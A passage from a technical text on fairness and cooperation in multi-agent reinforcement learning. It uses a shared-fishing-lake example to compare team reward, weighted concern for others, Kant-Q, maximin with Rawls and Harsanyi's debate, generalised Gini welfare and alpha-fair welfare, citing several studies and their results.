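Other researchers have tried to derive a separate signal for each agent. Some compare the team's reward with an estimate of what it would have been if one agent had acted differently. Others train a network to split the value of the team's situation into a part for each agent. These methods may not always be needed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites earlier work on the video game StarCraft in which agents that shared one neural network and learned from the team reward alone did as well as agents trained with these methods. The Avalon-M1 project itself trains a group of language-model agents on one collective signal, with no individual credit, and lets them work out their own roles. Sharing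 parameters probably helps a good deal here because every agent's experience improves the same network, an advantage that fishers learning separately don't have.

### How much an agent must care about others

Agents may not need to be trained on the full team reward. An agent's training reward can be defined as its own reward plus w times the sum of the other agents' rewards. At w = 0 the agent is selfish, and at w = 1 it maximises the team's total.

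Return to the fisher who takes one extra ton from a full lake that the group otherwise fishes sustainably. It gains 1 ton now, and if all N fishers share the 2-ton cut that refills the lake, each loses 2/N the next month. With a discount factor γ, the extra ton changes the fisher's training reward by

1 − 2γ(1 + (N − 1)w) / N

Restraint therefore pays when 2γ(1 + (N − 1)w)/N is at least 1, which means

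w ≥ (N/(2γ) − 1) / (N − 1)

| Fishers | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1 |

The required weight rises with the number of fishers but levels off at 1/(2γ), or about 0.56 when γ is 0.9. In a very large group, a fisher bears almost none of the loss, so restraint gives it a higher reward only if the others' loss of 2 tons, discounted and multiplied by w, outweighs its own gain of 1 ton. At γ = 0.5, only the full team reward is enough, and at lower values of γ even the team reward favours emptying the lake.

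This illustration depends heavily on its assumptions that the fishers already share the lake sustainably, know how it regrows, and respond to overfishing by splitting the cut without retaliating. If they instead threatened to take everything after any violation, selfish fishers would also hold back, as in the good equilibrium described earlier. And if the other four fishers each ask for 50 tons, the lake is lost whatever the fifth does, so no value of w gives it a reason to hold back. The formula gives the weight that keeps a cooperative group cooperating, but it doesn't predict whether a group of learners will learn to cooperate.

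A related measure has the same limitation. In *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024) add α times the group's total to each player's payoff and look for the smallest α at which some equilibrium is also best for the group. In their notation, each player gets R when both cooperate, and a player who exploits a cooperator gets T while the cooperator gets nothing. The smallest α is (T − R)/(2R − T) if T is greater than R, and zero otherwise. For the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, with R = 3 and T = 4, α is 0.5. Each player's own payoff then counts 1.5 times and the other's 0.5 times, so w is one third.

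For Stag Hunt, α is zero because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. With the two policies compared earlier, the lake is also a Stag Hunt, so its α is zero too, even though selfish learners emptied it in a month. Roesch and colleagues also trained agents on Harvest and Cleanup and found noticeably higher total reward with α = 100. That corresponds to w = 0.99, which is practically the team reward, so the experiment doesn't show how small an α would have been enough.

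### Estimating the weight by training agents

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, looked for the threshold experimentally. In their scheme each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. They define a game's self-interest level as the largest s at which all agents prefer to cooperate. In terms of the weight on others,

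w = (1 − s) / ((N − 1)s)

On the five-fisher lake, the threshold of 0.44 means that each fisher keeps 36% of its catch and gives 16% to each of the other four.

Willis and colleagues used games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. Two of these, Commons Harvest and Clean Up, are seven-player versions of the apple games. The researchers first trained one agent to learn how the game works, then added players one at a time. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four did well in all five training runs, but with five to seven players the agents began stripping the trees. The researchers deliberately started from these selfish agents to test whether a given s could move a group out of a bad equilibrium. They lowered s in steps, trained for 9,000 episodes at each, and compared the group's total reward with the best total they had measured. The self-interest level is the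 largest s at which a statistical test shows no significant shortfall from that best total.

| Share kept (s) | Weight on others (w) | Total reward, Commons Harvest | Total reward, Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.20 | 208 | |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | | 4,313 |

The researchers conclude that the self-interest level lies between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. The required w is therefore roughly 0.33 to 0.40 in Commons Harvest and 0.40 to 0.50 in Clean Up. The Commons Harvest result looks fairly solid, since the total nearly doubles between one step and the next. The Clean Up result depends on the cut-off for significance. At s = 0.29 the p-value was 0.06, which counts as a shortfall at the researchers' cut-off of 0.1 but not at the more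 common 0.05. With the 0.05 cut-off, Clean Up would have the same range as Commons Harvest.

The lake formula gives a w of 0.48 for seven fishers and γ = 0.9, which is close to these figures. The games differ so much that this may be a coincidence. In all three cases, however, agents need to give others substantial weight, but much less than they give themselves.

The threshold also depends on the agents' prior training. When Willis and colleagues began with agents that had only played alone, the group learned to cooperate at a slightly higher s than the estimated level, though more slowly. In both games, these groups did best at the self-interest level and somewhat worse with the full team reward. The researchers suspect that a larger personal stake makes credit assignment easier and laziness less likely.

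That advantage probably shrinks as groups grow. At the lake's threshold for 200 fishers, each fisher keeps less than 1% of its catch. Lowering w from 1 to 0.55 reduces the noise from the other fishers' experiments by less than half, so the effect of a fisher's own choice is still hard to detect.

A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a dilemma by their definition. Total reward was highest when one of its five players defected, and sharing rewards made the results slightly worse.

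Maximising the sum of rewards can leave some agents with no harvest of their own, as recordings from Clean Up show. Before reward sharing, three agents in one group cleaned the river at the start of each episode and left once apples appeared. With reward sharing, one of the three became a full-time cleaner and picked no apples. Willis and colleagues describe the sharing as a contract, under which the cleaner receives part of every apple the others eat. If a designer applies the same formula only to the training signal, the cleaner behaves the same way but its return from the environment is zero. In Commons Harvest, the researchers note that a group on team reward would collect more, and so achieve a higher sum, if one agent harvested as it had learned to do alone and the other six stood idle in an empty corner.

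### Team reward on the lake

Bharadwaj and colleagues test the team reward on the lake with 5, 10, 100 and 200 fishers and a lake sized in proportion to their number. Each fisher learns separately, keeping a table of estimates of the long-run value of each permitted catch at each stock level, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. During training it picks a random catch with a fixed probability, the exploration rate, and otherwise picks the catch it currently rates highest. After a million training steps, exploration stops and the group fishes for twelve months, starting with a full lake. The results below are averages over five training runs.

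| Fishers | Exploration rate | Months survived | Catch per fisher (tons) | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 12 | 113 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 12 | 62 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 12 | 2 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 12 | 107 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 12 | 30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 12 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 32 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 10 | 40 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 0.74 |
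| 200 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 24 | 0.62 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 48 | 0.59 |

Fishers rewarded for their own catch emptied the lake in the first month at every group size and exploration rate. With the team reward, a group of five that explored little came within 6% of the sustainable maximum of 120 tons each, but split the catch about as unequally as in outcome C. Bharadwaj and colleagues explain that the team reward depends only on the total, so the fishers learn how much the group should take and settle on an arbitrary division of it.

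At the highest exploration rate, the same five fishers preserved the lake but caught almost nothing. A rough calculation suggests why. The eight permitted catches average 21 tons, so if half of all choices during training are random, random catches alone exceed 10 tons per fisher per month, which is above the sustainable limit. The best deliberate choice is then to take nothing, and the fishers continue to take nothing after the random fishing stops. At an exploration rate of 0.3, the same calculation allows deliberate catches of about 5.2 tons, and the five fishers asked for 5.2 tons on average from a full lake. They had apparently learned the right policy for a lake with a lot of random fishing. The ten fishers who caught nothing at all received a perfect equality score because their catches were all the same.

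The pattern changes with 200 fishers. With little exploration, they asked for 28 tons each and lost the lake in the first month, just like selfish fishers. More exploration helped, perhaps because each fisher then tried its low-rated catches five times as often. But even the best of these groups lost the lake before mid-year. This fits the credit-assignment problem, since each fisher's catch makes up only one two-hundredth of the signal it learns from. The researchers trained fishers only at w = 0 and w = 1, so we don't know how an intermediate weight would have done.

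### Learning the action that everyone should take

Bharadwaj and colleagues propose a different method, Kant-Q, based on the economist John Roemer's idea of a Kantian equilibrium. Each agent chooses the action that would be best for it if all of them took it, rather than the best action given what the others do. On the full lake, that action is to catch 10 tons.

A Kant-Q agent learns from its own reward and doesn't see the other agents' rewards. After each step, it also finds out whether all agents chose the same action. If they did, it updates its estimate of what that action is worth when everyone takes it. Otherwise it changes nothing. The other agents' changing behaviour therefore affects how often it updates its estimates but not the values it learns, and all agents' estimates provably converge to the same values.

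Agents that explore independently almost never match. With five fishers, eight possible catches and an exploration rate of 0.5, the chance that all five try a particular catch that none of them currently prefers is (0.5/8)⁵, or about one in a million. Five fishers trained with Kant-Q and independent exploration lost the lake after 5.4 months on average, and 200 fishers lost it in the first month. Kant-Q needs shared exploration, in which all agents start from the same random seed and so try the same random action at every step. Every step then counts as a match, and training time hardly depends on group size. With shared exploration, each fisher caught 120 tons with an equality of 1.00 in all four group sizes.

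Part of this success comes from ruling out most of what a group could do. If everyone in a symmetric game follows the same policy, everyone has the same expected return, so the policy that is best for one agent also gives the highest total available to agents that act alike. Requiring a shared policy excludes unequal splits such as C and E, as well as divisions of labour in which some agents clean a river while others pick apples. The method also requires that agents have the same possible actions, value the outcomes equally and observe the same state. This rules out Harvest as usually played, where each agent sees only its own surroundings. The method also preserves the stock only where doing so raises the total within the horizon. Fishers who cared only about the twelve-month total would all want everyone to take 20 tons in the last month, which is outcome D.

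Kant-Q agents also have no defence against an agent that doesn't follow the method. Suppose four of them share the lake with an outsider that always asks for 50 tons. In the first month they take 10 tons each and the outsider takes 50, which leaves 10 tons to grow to 20. The four then ask for nothing, as everyone should when the stock is so low, and the outsider takes the remaining 20. It ends the year with 70 tons, and they have 10 each. If the outsider is present during training, the four may not learn the cooperative policy, because they get no updates for any action the outsider never takes. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest having agents test whether the others reason the same way and switch to self-interested play when they don't.

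## Maximising the reward of the worst-off agent

The maximin rule judges a group by its worst-off member. For N agents with returns R₁ to R_N, the social welfare function is

W = min(R₁, R₂, …, R_N)

and the best outcome is the one with the largest W. On the five-fisher lake, the lowest catch is 130 tons in D (late depletion), 120 in A (equal restraint), 40 in C (unequal restraint), 20 in B (immediate depletion) and 0 in E (one fisher shut out). Maximin ranks the outcomes in that order. The sum of rewards put A, C and E level, whereas maximin separates them and moves E to last place.

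Maximin can rank an unequal outcome above an equal one. All five fishers catch the same amount in B, while in C the most successful catches five times as much as the least successful. C still ranks higher because its worst-off fisher catches twice as much as anyone in B. Maximin also does not protect the fish. It ranks D first even though the lake ends up empty, unless the designer also counts the people who might fish there in later years.

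### Ties, lotteries and a second meaning

Suppose one fisher catches 20 tons and the other four catch 145 each. The minimum is 20, as in B, so maximin ranks the two outcomes as equally good, even though four fishers are far better off than in B and nobody is worse off. Leximin also compares the worst-off agents first, but it breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on. The second-lowest catch here is 145 tons, compared with 20 in B, so leximin ranks B lower.

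When returns depend on chance, as they often do, a designer has to decide whether to average before or after taking the minimum. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages first and uses the lowest of the agents' expected returns. If the fishers draw lots at the start of each year to decide who is shut out, as in E, each catches 120 tons on average, so the lottery is as good as A by this definition. But somebody catches nothing every year, so the average of the yearly minimum is 0.

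Game theorists use "maximin" differently, to mean the most that an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a two-player example in which each agent secures its guaranteed payoff of 1 by defecting, but mutual cooperation is best for the worse-off agent. On the lake, under Bharadwaj and colleagues' rules, a fisher can guarantee itself about 20 tons by asking for 50 in the first month. If all five did so, the result would be B.

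### Rawls's argument

John Rawls made the philosophical case for maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their talents or even what they value. Harsanyi's chooser is in a similar position but assumes an equal chance of being each member of society, whereas Rawls's choosers have no probabilities to work with.

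Rawls argued that people choosing principles of justice would start from an equal division, because nobody can expect more than an equal share and nobody has a reason to accept less. They would then allow inequalities that make everyone better off, such as higher pay that encourages more productive work. To decide how much inequality to allow, they would look at society from the position of its worst-off members. This leads to what Rawls calls the difference principle, which requires social and economic inequalities to bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. He also states a leximin version, but generally uses the simpler one.

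He supports this with the rule that, under uncertainty, one should pick the option whose worst result is least bad. In his example, one option could lose $700, another could lose $800, and the third gains at least $500. The rule selects the third, although its maximum gain is $800, compared with $1,200 and $1,400 for the others. The example is a weak test of the rule because, if the three possible circumstances are equally likely, the third option also has the highest average, $633 against $433 for each of the others.

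Rawls accepts that the maximin rule is usually a poor guide, but considers it reasonable when the chooser has little idea of the probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the guaranteed minimum, and would find the worst results of the other options hard to accept. He argues that the choice behind the veil of ignorance has all three features. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974), he called the principle of fairness and the decision rule "two very different things" and set out to defend the principle without relying on the rule.

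To apply these conditions to the lake, suppose each fisher feeds a village that needs 40 tons a year and has little use for more. A, C and D guarantee every village enough and E does not, which is a good reason to rank E below them. But the same reasoning does not support ranking B above E, as maximin does, because every village goes short in B and only one does in E. Rawls's conditions favour maximin when some option secures an acceptable minimum, and neither B nor E does.

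Rawls also limited the principle to the "basic structure" of a society, meaning its constitution and main economic and social arrangements, because these shape people's prospects from birth. He saw no reason to assume that the same principles would suit private associations or smaller groups. Even within the basic structure, equal basic liberties come first, and positions must be open to all under fair conditions. A training reward for one year's fishing is far from being part of a basic structure, though rules that decide who may fish for decades come closer.

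### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi thought the decision rule irrational because someone who followed it would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a tedious one in New York, however small the risk of a crash on the flight to Chicago. He also objected on moral grounds that the difference principle gives the worst-off person absolute priority. If a doctor had enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients, the principle would require giving it to the one who was also dying of cancer and might gain a few months, rather than to the one who would recover fully.

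The sacrifice can be large. In the lake example, if a designer had to choose between C and an outcome in which every fisher catches 41 tons, maximin would select the equal catches. The worst-off fisher would gain 1 ton, and the other four would lose a combined 396 tons.

Rawls considered a similar case, in which gains of a billion dollars for the better-off depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. He answered that such choices don't arise under just institutions. Up to a point, improving the prospects of the better-off also improves those of the worst-off. Something like this holds on the lake when all the fishers are alike. If the group can arrange 41 tons each, it can also arrange 120 each, so nobody has to choose between 41 each and C.

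Maximising the minimum reward works badly when one agent is much less productive than the others. Suppose the fifth fisher lands only one ton for every ten it takes out of the water. If the other four share the sustainable catch, each lands 150 tons a year and the fifth lands nothing. To maximise the minimum, the fifth has to take about 36 of the 50 tons available each month, and all five then land about 43 tons a year. The total landed falls from 600 tons to 214. Readers may reasonably disagree about whether this is fair, but the designer has to choose between a higher total and a higher minimum.

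Rawls replied to the medical example by saying that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", a phrase Harsanyi quotes in a postscript. Harsanyi answered that the size of the group makes no difference, because a country also has to decide whether to spend its medical resources on the patients who would benefit most or on the most hopelessly ill. This answers the claim about scale, but does not show that principles for a constitution must also govern every decision made under it.

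Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, traces the disagreement to different moral ideals, so it may not come from a mistake in decision theory by either side. Rawls excludes probabilities to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's equal chances represent impersonality.

Harsanyi did accept maximin as a practical approximation, for instance in designing taxes, because the designer needs to know less about what money is worth to different people. For example, maximin ranks the five outcomes in the same order if every fisher's utility is the square root of its catch. But the designer still has to know who is worst off. Adding 1,000 to the fifth fisher's return in every outcome would not change the ranking by sums, but it would move E from last to first under maximin, because the lowest return in E would then be 150.

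### Generalised Gini welfare

A designer who wants to favour the worst-off without ignoring everyone else can use generalised Gini welfare. Sort the returns from the lowest, R₍₁₎, to the highest, R₍N₎, and take a weighted sum:

W = w₁R₍₁₎ + w₂R₍₂₎ + … + w_N R₍N₎

The weights add up to 1, and each is smaller than the one before. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) explain in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* that equal weights would give the average return, and putting all the weight on w₁ would give maximin. If each weight is vastly larger than the next, the result is leximin.

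With five fishers, the weights could be 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, each divided by 15. For C, this gives

(5 × 40 + 4 × 80 + 3 × 120 + 2 × 160 + 1 × 200) / 15 = 93.3

and for E it gives (5 × 0 + 10 × 150) / 15 = 100. E now ranks above C, the reverse of maximin's order. The last column of the table uses weights that halve at each step: 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, each divided by 31.

| Outcome | Sum | Minimum | Weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Weights 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 |
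|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 600 | 40 | 93.3 | 73.5 |
| D | 650 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| E | 600 | 0 | 100 | 72.6 |

The halving weights put C narrowly ahead again. B would rank above E as well only if the worst-off fisher had more than 87% of the total weight. The choice of weights is therefore a moral decision, and two sets that both favour the worst-off can lead to different conclusions about whether to accept an outcome in which somebody gets nothing.

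Siddique and colleagues require a fair rule to prefer an outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody, to treat identical agents alike, and to favour transfers from a better-off agent to a worse-off one if the gap between them shrinks. Generalised Gini welfare with positive, decreasing weights meets all three requirements. Under maximin, such transfers don't always change the score. If the top fisher in C gives 10 tons to the fisher with 80, the minimum stays at 40, while generalised Gini welfare with the weights 5 to 1 rises by 2.

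The Sustainability Index of Lee and colleagues belongs to this family. For five agents, generalised Gini welfare with weights of 9/25, 7/25, 5/25, 3/25 and 1/25 equals the average return multiplied by (1 − the Gini coefficient), which is one-fifth of their index.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) describes two other ways to soften maximin: replacing the minimum with a smooth approximation, or optimising a fraction of the lowest rewards instead of only the lowest. The paper combines several reward functions rather than several agents' returns. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that maximin is the limit of a family of rules with an adjustable fairness exponent.

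### Learning from the minimum

Suppose every fisher's training reward is the group's lowest catch. In C, that is the fifth fisher's 40 tons. If the top fisher catches 10 tons less and the middle one 10 tons more, everyone's reward is still 40. The other four fishers get a useful signal only when their actions change what the fifth one catches. One fisher's catch had a small effect on the team reward, but it usually has no effect on this one. In a group of 200, this may be true for up to 199 fishers.

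Equal catches cause a different difficulty. If all five fishers catch 10 tons, the minimum falls by a ton when one of them catches a ton less but doesn't change when one catches a ton more, so the objective has a kink at this point. *Anchor-Changing Regularized Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that ordinary subgradient methods, which can handle kinks, guarantee only that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many steps. The paper's method replaces the minimum with a contest in which an opponent shifts weight towards the lowest returns while the learner improves the weighted sum. On the lake, the opponent would concentrate on the fifth fisher until its catch approached the fourth's, and then begin to weight both.

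Fairness may also require memory. Suppose the fifth fisher has caught nothing for six months while the others have caught 75 tons each. All five could still end the year with 120 tons if the fifth took 20 tons a month from now on and the others took 7.5 each. But the lake is as full as it was in January, so a policy that reacts only to the stock has no information about the fifth fisher's shortfall. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found that giving policies a record of the rewards so far made the results fairer. Letting policies choose at random also helped, for the same reason that a lottery evens out the fishers' expected catches.

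Rotating a costly job among agents is another way to raise the minimum reward. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an automated researcher rewrites the instructions for a language model that writes policies for games like Cleanup. The policies gave agents fixed roles when the objective was the sum of rewards, but when it was the minimum, the rewritten instructions ruled out permanent cleaners and supplied a formula for rotating the job. They also included a warning example in which eight agents earn 200 each and two lose 100 each, giving a total of 1,400 but a minimum of −100.

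### RAWL-E: a bonus for raising the minimum

Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, adjusted each agent's own reward according to changes in the well-being of the worst-off agent. After each action, a RAWL-E agent compares the minimum well-being before and after, and receives a bonus of 0.4 if it rose. The formula subtracts 0.4 if the minimum fell, though in the description of the experiment this penalty applies only to an agent that could have raised the minimum and didn't. Agents therefore get feedback during the episode instead of a single figure at the end. The bonus is the same however much the minimum rose.

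Four agents gather berries on a grid that starts with 12. They can eat a berry or throw it to another agent. Their health declines over time, and an agent dies if its health reaches zero. An agent's well-being is an estimate of how long it has left to live, based on its health and the berries it carries. In the allotment scenario, each agent can pick only in its own plot, and some plots yield more than others. In the capabilities scenario, tall agents can reach only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground.

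The researchers trained a baseline group without the bonus and compared the two groups over 2,000 test episodes of up to 50 steps. The averages were as follows:

| Measure | Allotment, baseline | Allotment, RAWL-E | Capabilities, baseline | Capabilities, RAWL-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 | 5.81 | 7.69 |
| Gini index of well-being | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 | 35.25 | 37.05 |
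| Fewest berries eaten by an agent | 3.79 | 4.50 | 3.62 | 3.98 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 | 16.52 | 16.96 |
| Episode length (steps) | 47.36 | 48.19 | 38.07 | 40.50 |

In the allotments, minimum well-being rose by half and the Gini index of well-being halved. The average well-being of the other three agents also rose, from about 14.8 to 16.3, so the experiment never produced the conflict that worried Harsanyi. RAWL-E agents also made more use of cooperative habits, such as throwing a berry when their own health was high and a neighbour's well-being was low. However, neither the number of berries eaten by the worst-off agent nor the total eaten rose significantly in either scenario.

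The bonus may not account for the whole difference. Both groups earned 0.5 for throwing a berry, so the baseline agents already had a reason to help. To compensate for the bonus, Woodgate and colleagues reduced the RAWL-E agents' rewards for finding and eating a berry from 1.0 to 0.8 each, which made throwing more attractive relative to eating even without the bonus. The printed settings are also inconsistent with the results. An agent that starts with 5.0 health and loses 0.01 per step cannot die within 50 steps, yet some groups died out before then, so at least one setting was probably different in the actual runs.

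An eaten berry always grows back somewhere on the grid, so harvesting can't reduce the future supply. The study therefore does not test depletion. When Woodgate and colleagues report greater sustainability, they mean higher total welfare and longer survival of the agents.

On the lake, a similar bonus for raising the lowest cumulative catch would be weak protection against overfishing. If one fisher took 50 tons in the first month and the others took 10 each, the lowest catch would still rise from 0 to 10, and the overfisher would collect the bonus along with everyone else. Fishers who showed restraint would collect twelve bonuses over a year, compared with only one if they emptied the lake immediately. But selfish learners emptied the lake even though they already stood to gain 100 tons each from restraint.

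### PriENE: combining several principles

Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, tested maximin alongside other principles. Their PriENE agents receive the average of several bonuses and penalties. The utilitarian signal depends on whether total well-being rose, the maximin signal on whether the minimum rose, and the egalitarian signal on whether agents moved closer to the average. Other groups learned from only one of these signals, and an egoistic group had only its own reward. Each agent could collect berries of one colour, and some colours were more plentiful. The preliminary results, averaged over 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps, were:

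| Group | Total | Highest | Lowest | Gini index | Episode length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 69.12 | 35.48 | 2.06 | 0.43 | 95.08 |
| Utilitarian | 77.14 | 42.90 | 1.96 | 0.48 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 79.51 | 37.95 | 2.09 | 0.42 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarian | 65.82 | 29.28 | 3.23 | 0.38 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 78.64 | 35.00 | 2.81 | 0.37 | 106.85 |

PriENE beat each single-principle group on that principle's own measure: a Gini index of 0.37 against 0.38 for the egalitarian group, a minimum of 2.81 berries against 2.09 for the maximin group, and a total of 78.64 berries against 77.14 for the utilitarian group. However, the egalitarian group had the highest minimum, and the maximin group had the highest total.

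Some of these gaps may be due to chance. Woodgate and Ajmeri report only averages, but in the RAWL-E study the standard deviation of total berries eaten was about 60% of the mean. If the spread was similar here, two averages over 1,000 episodes could easily differ by 2 berries by chance, so a lead of 1.5 in the total is weak evidence of a real difference. PriENE's group also survived longer, and the utilitarian group gathered slightly more per step, about 0.77 berries against 0.74.

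The gap in the minimum is too large to dismiss this way. Agents trained with the maximin signal had a minimum of 2.09, hardly better than the egoists' 2.06, probably because this signal changes only when the worst-off agent's situation changes, which gives the others little to learn from. The egalitarian signal depends on every agent's distance from the average, and the utilitarian signal on everyone's well-being, so both can guide an agent when the minimum doesn't change. The combined signal is also finer, because if each principle gives a positive, zero or negative signal of the same size, the average of the three can take seven values instead of three. An agent can then learn to prefer an action that satisfies all three principles to one that satisfies only one. Training groups on each pair of principles would show which principles the improvement depends on.

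## Proportional fairness and the range between sum and minimum

Generalised Gini welfare weights each agent by its rank, so the poorest agent gets the largest weight no matter how far behind it is. Alpha-fair welfare, which network engineers use to divide bandwidth among users, bases the weight on how much the agent has. Raising its one parameter, the fairness exponent α, gradually shifts the objective from maximising the sum of rewards to maximising the reward of the worst-off agent.

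### One exponent from the sum to the minimum

For N agents with returns R₁ to R_N, alpha-fair welfare is

W = U(R₁) + U(R₂) + … + U(R_N)

where U(R) = R^(1 − α) / (1 − α) if α is not 1, and U(R) = ln R if α = 1.

When α is 0, U(R) is R, and the rule adds up the returns. At higher values, an extra ton counts for less the more a fisher already has, because a small gain has a weight of 1/R^α. In C (unequal restraint), the poorest fisher catches 40 tons and the richest 200. An extra ton for the poorest counts 5 times as much as one for the richest when α is 1, and 25 times as much when α is 2. When α is very large, practically only the lowest return matters.

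The rule with α = 1 is called proportional fairness. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) defines a division as proportionally fair if no feasible alternative makes the sum of everyone's percentage changes positive. C fails this test because if the richest fisher gave 10 tons to the poorest, the richest would lose 5% of its catch and the poorest would gain 25%. Maximising the sum of the logarithms of the returns is the same as maximising their product. The Nth root of that product is the geometric mean of the returns, known as Nash welfare.

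The table compares exponents by converting each outcome on the lake into the equal catch per fisher that the rule would rank just as high. This catch is the generalised mean, ((R₁^(1 − α) + … + R_N^(1 − α)) / N)^(1/(1 − α)), which becomes the geometric mean at α = 1.

| Outcome | α = 0 (sum) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (Nash) | α = 2 | α = 10 | Very large α (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, equal restraint | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
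| B, immediate depletion | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C, unequal restraint | 120 | 112 | 104 | 88 | 48 | 40 |
| D, late depletion | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| E, one fisher shut out | 120 | 96 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C ranks above E at every positive exponent in the table, the reverse of their order on the equality measure. Once α exceeds about 0.89, E also ranks below B, as it does under maximin. D still ranks first at every exponent.

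The choice of exponent matters more when equality is expensive. Suppose again that the fifth fisher lands only one ton for every ten it takes out of the water, and the group takes out 50 tons a month. The best division for each exponent is then:

| α | Landed by each of the other four (tons a year) | Landed by the fifth | Total landed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 146 | 1.5 | 587 |
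| 1 | 120 | 12 | 492 |
| 2 | 84 | 26 | 362 |
| Very large | 43 | 43 | 214 |

At α = 1, all five fishers take the same amount from the lake, but the fifth lands a tenth as much as each of the others. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, warn that the best policy can change greatly with the exponent, and that the people affected may disagree about which exponent to use. They compute a small portfolio of policies in which, for any exponent from sum to minimum, at least one policy is close to the best. People can then compare the outcomes of these few policies without first agreeing on an exponent.

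### Scaling, constants and zeros

Under the sum, slightly rescaling one fisher's reward was enough to give that fisher the entire catch. Nash welfare avoids this problem because multiplying one fisher's returns by any positive number multiplies the product of returns by the same number in every outcome, so the ranking of outcomes doesn't change. Fan, Peng and colleagues point out in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that designers therefore don't need to tune the agents' reward scales against each other.

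In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023), this property becomes part of an argument that Nash welfare is the only acceptable rule. Mandal and Gan impose four conditions:

- A policy that is better for someone and worse for nobody must score higher.
- Swapping the agents' names must not change the score.
- If one policy scores between two others, some mixture of those two must score the same as it does.
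- The comparison between two policies may depend only on the ratio of each agent's returns under them.

Only Nash welfare, or a rule that ranks policies the same way, meets all four conditions. The ratio condition is the controversial one, and both maximin and generalised Gini welfare violate it. Under this condition, a rise from 1 ton to 2 counts the same as a rise from 100 to 200. That is reasonable if nobody knows how to compare one agent's rewards with another's, but hard to accept if every fisher feeds a village that needs 40 tons a year.

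Mandal and Gan also prove that the policy with the highest Nash welfare gives each agent at least 1/N of what it would get under maximin. The unproductive fisher in the example is guaranteed about 8.6 tons and lands 12.

Adding a constant to one agent's returns can still change the ranking, as it can under maximin. If the fifth fisher has other income worth 1,000 tons in every outcome, Nash welfare ranks E first instead of last. This change makes sense if the income is real, but not if the constant is a programming accident, such as a per-step bonus that only one agent's reward includes.

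A single zero return makes the product zero, so E scores no better than a year in which nobody catches anything. A common remedy is to add a small constant to every return before taking logarithms, but the ranking can then depend on the constant's size. With a constant of 0.1 tons, E scores the same as an equal catch of about 35 tons and ranks above B. With 0.001 tons, it scores the same as an equal catch of about 14 tons and ranks below B.

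Negative returns have no logarithm, and they occur in games where agents can harm one another. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), one group of learners in Commons Harvest finished with a total return of −1,935 because its agents kept firing their beams at each other.

### Weight on others in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Proportional fairness also changes how much an agent must care about others before cooperation pays. Xu and colleagues give each player the logarithm of its own payoff plus w times the logarithm of the other player's. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, T the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, and S the payoff for being exploited. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

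(1 + w) log R ≥ log T + w log S

which gives

w ≥ (log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

With plain payoffs, the same calculation gives w ≥ (T − R) / (R − S).

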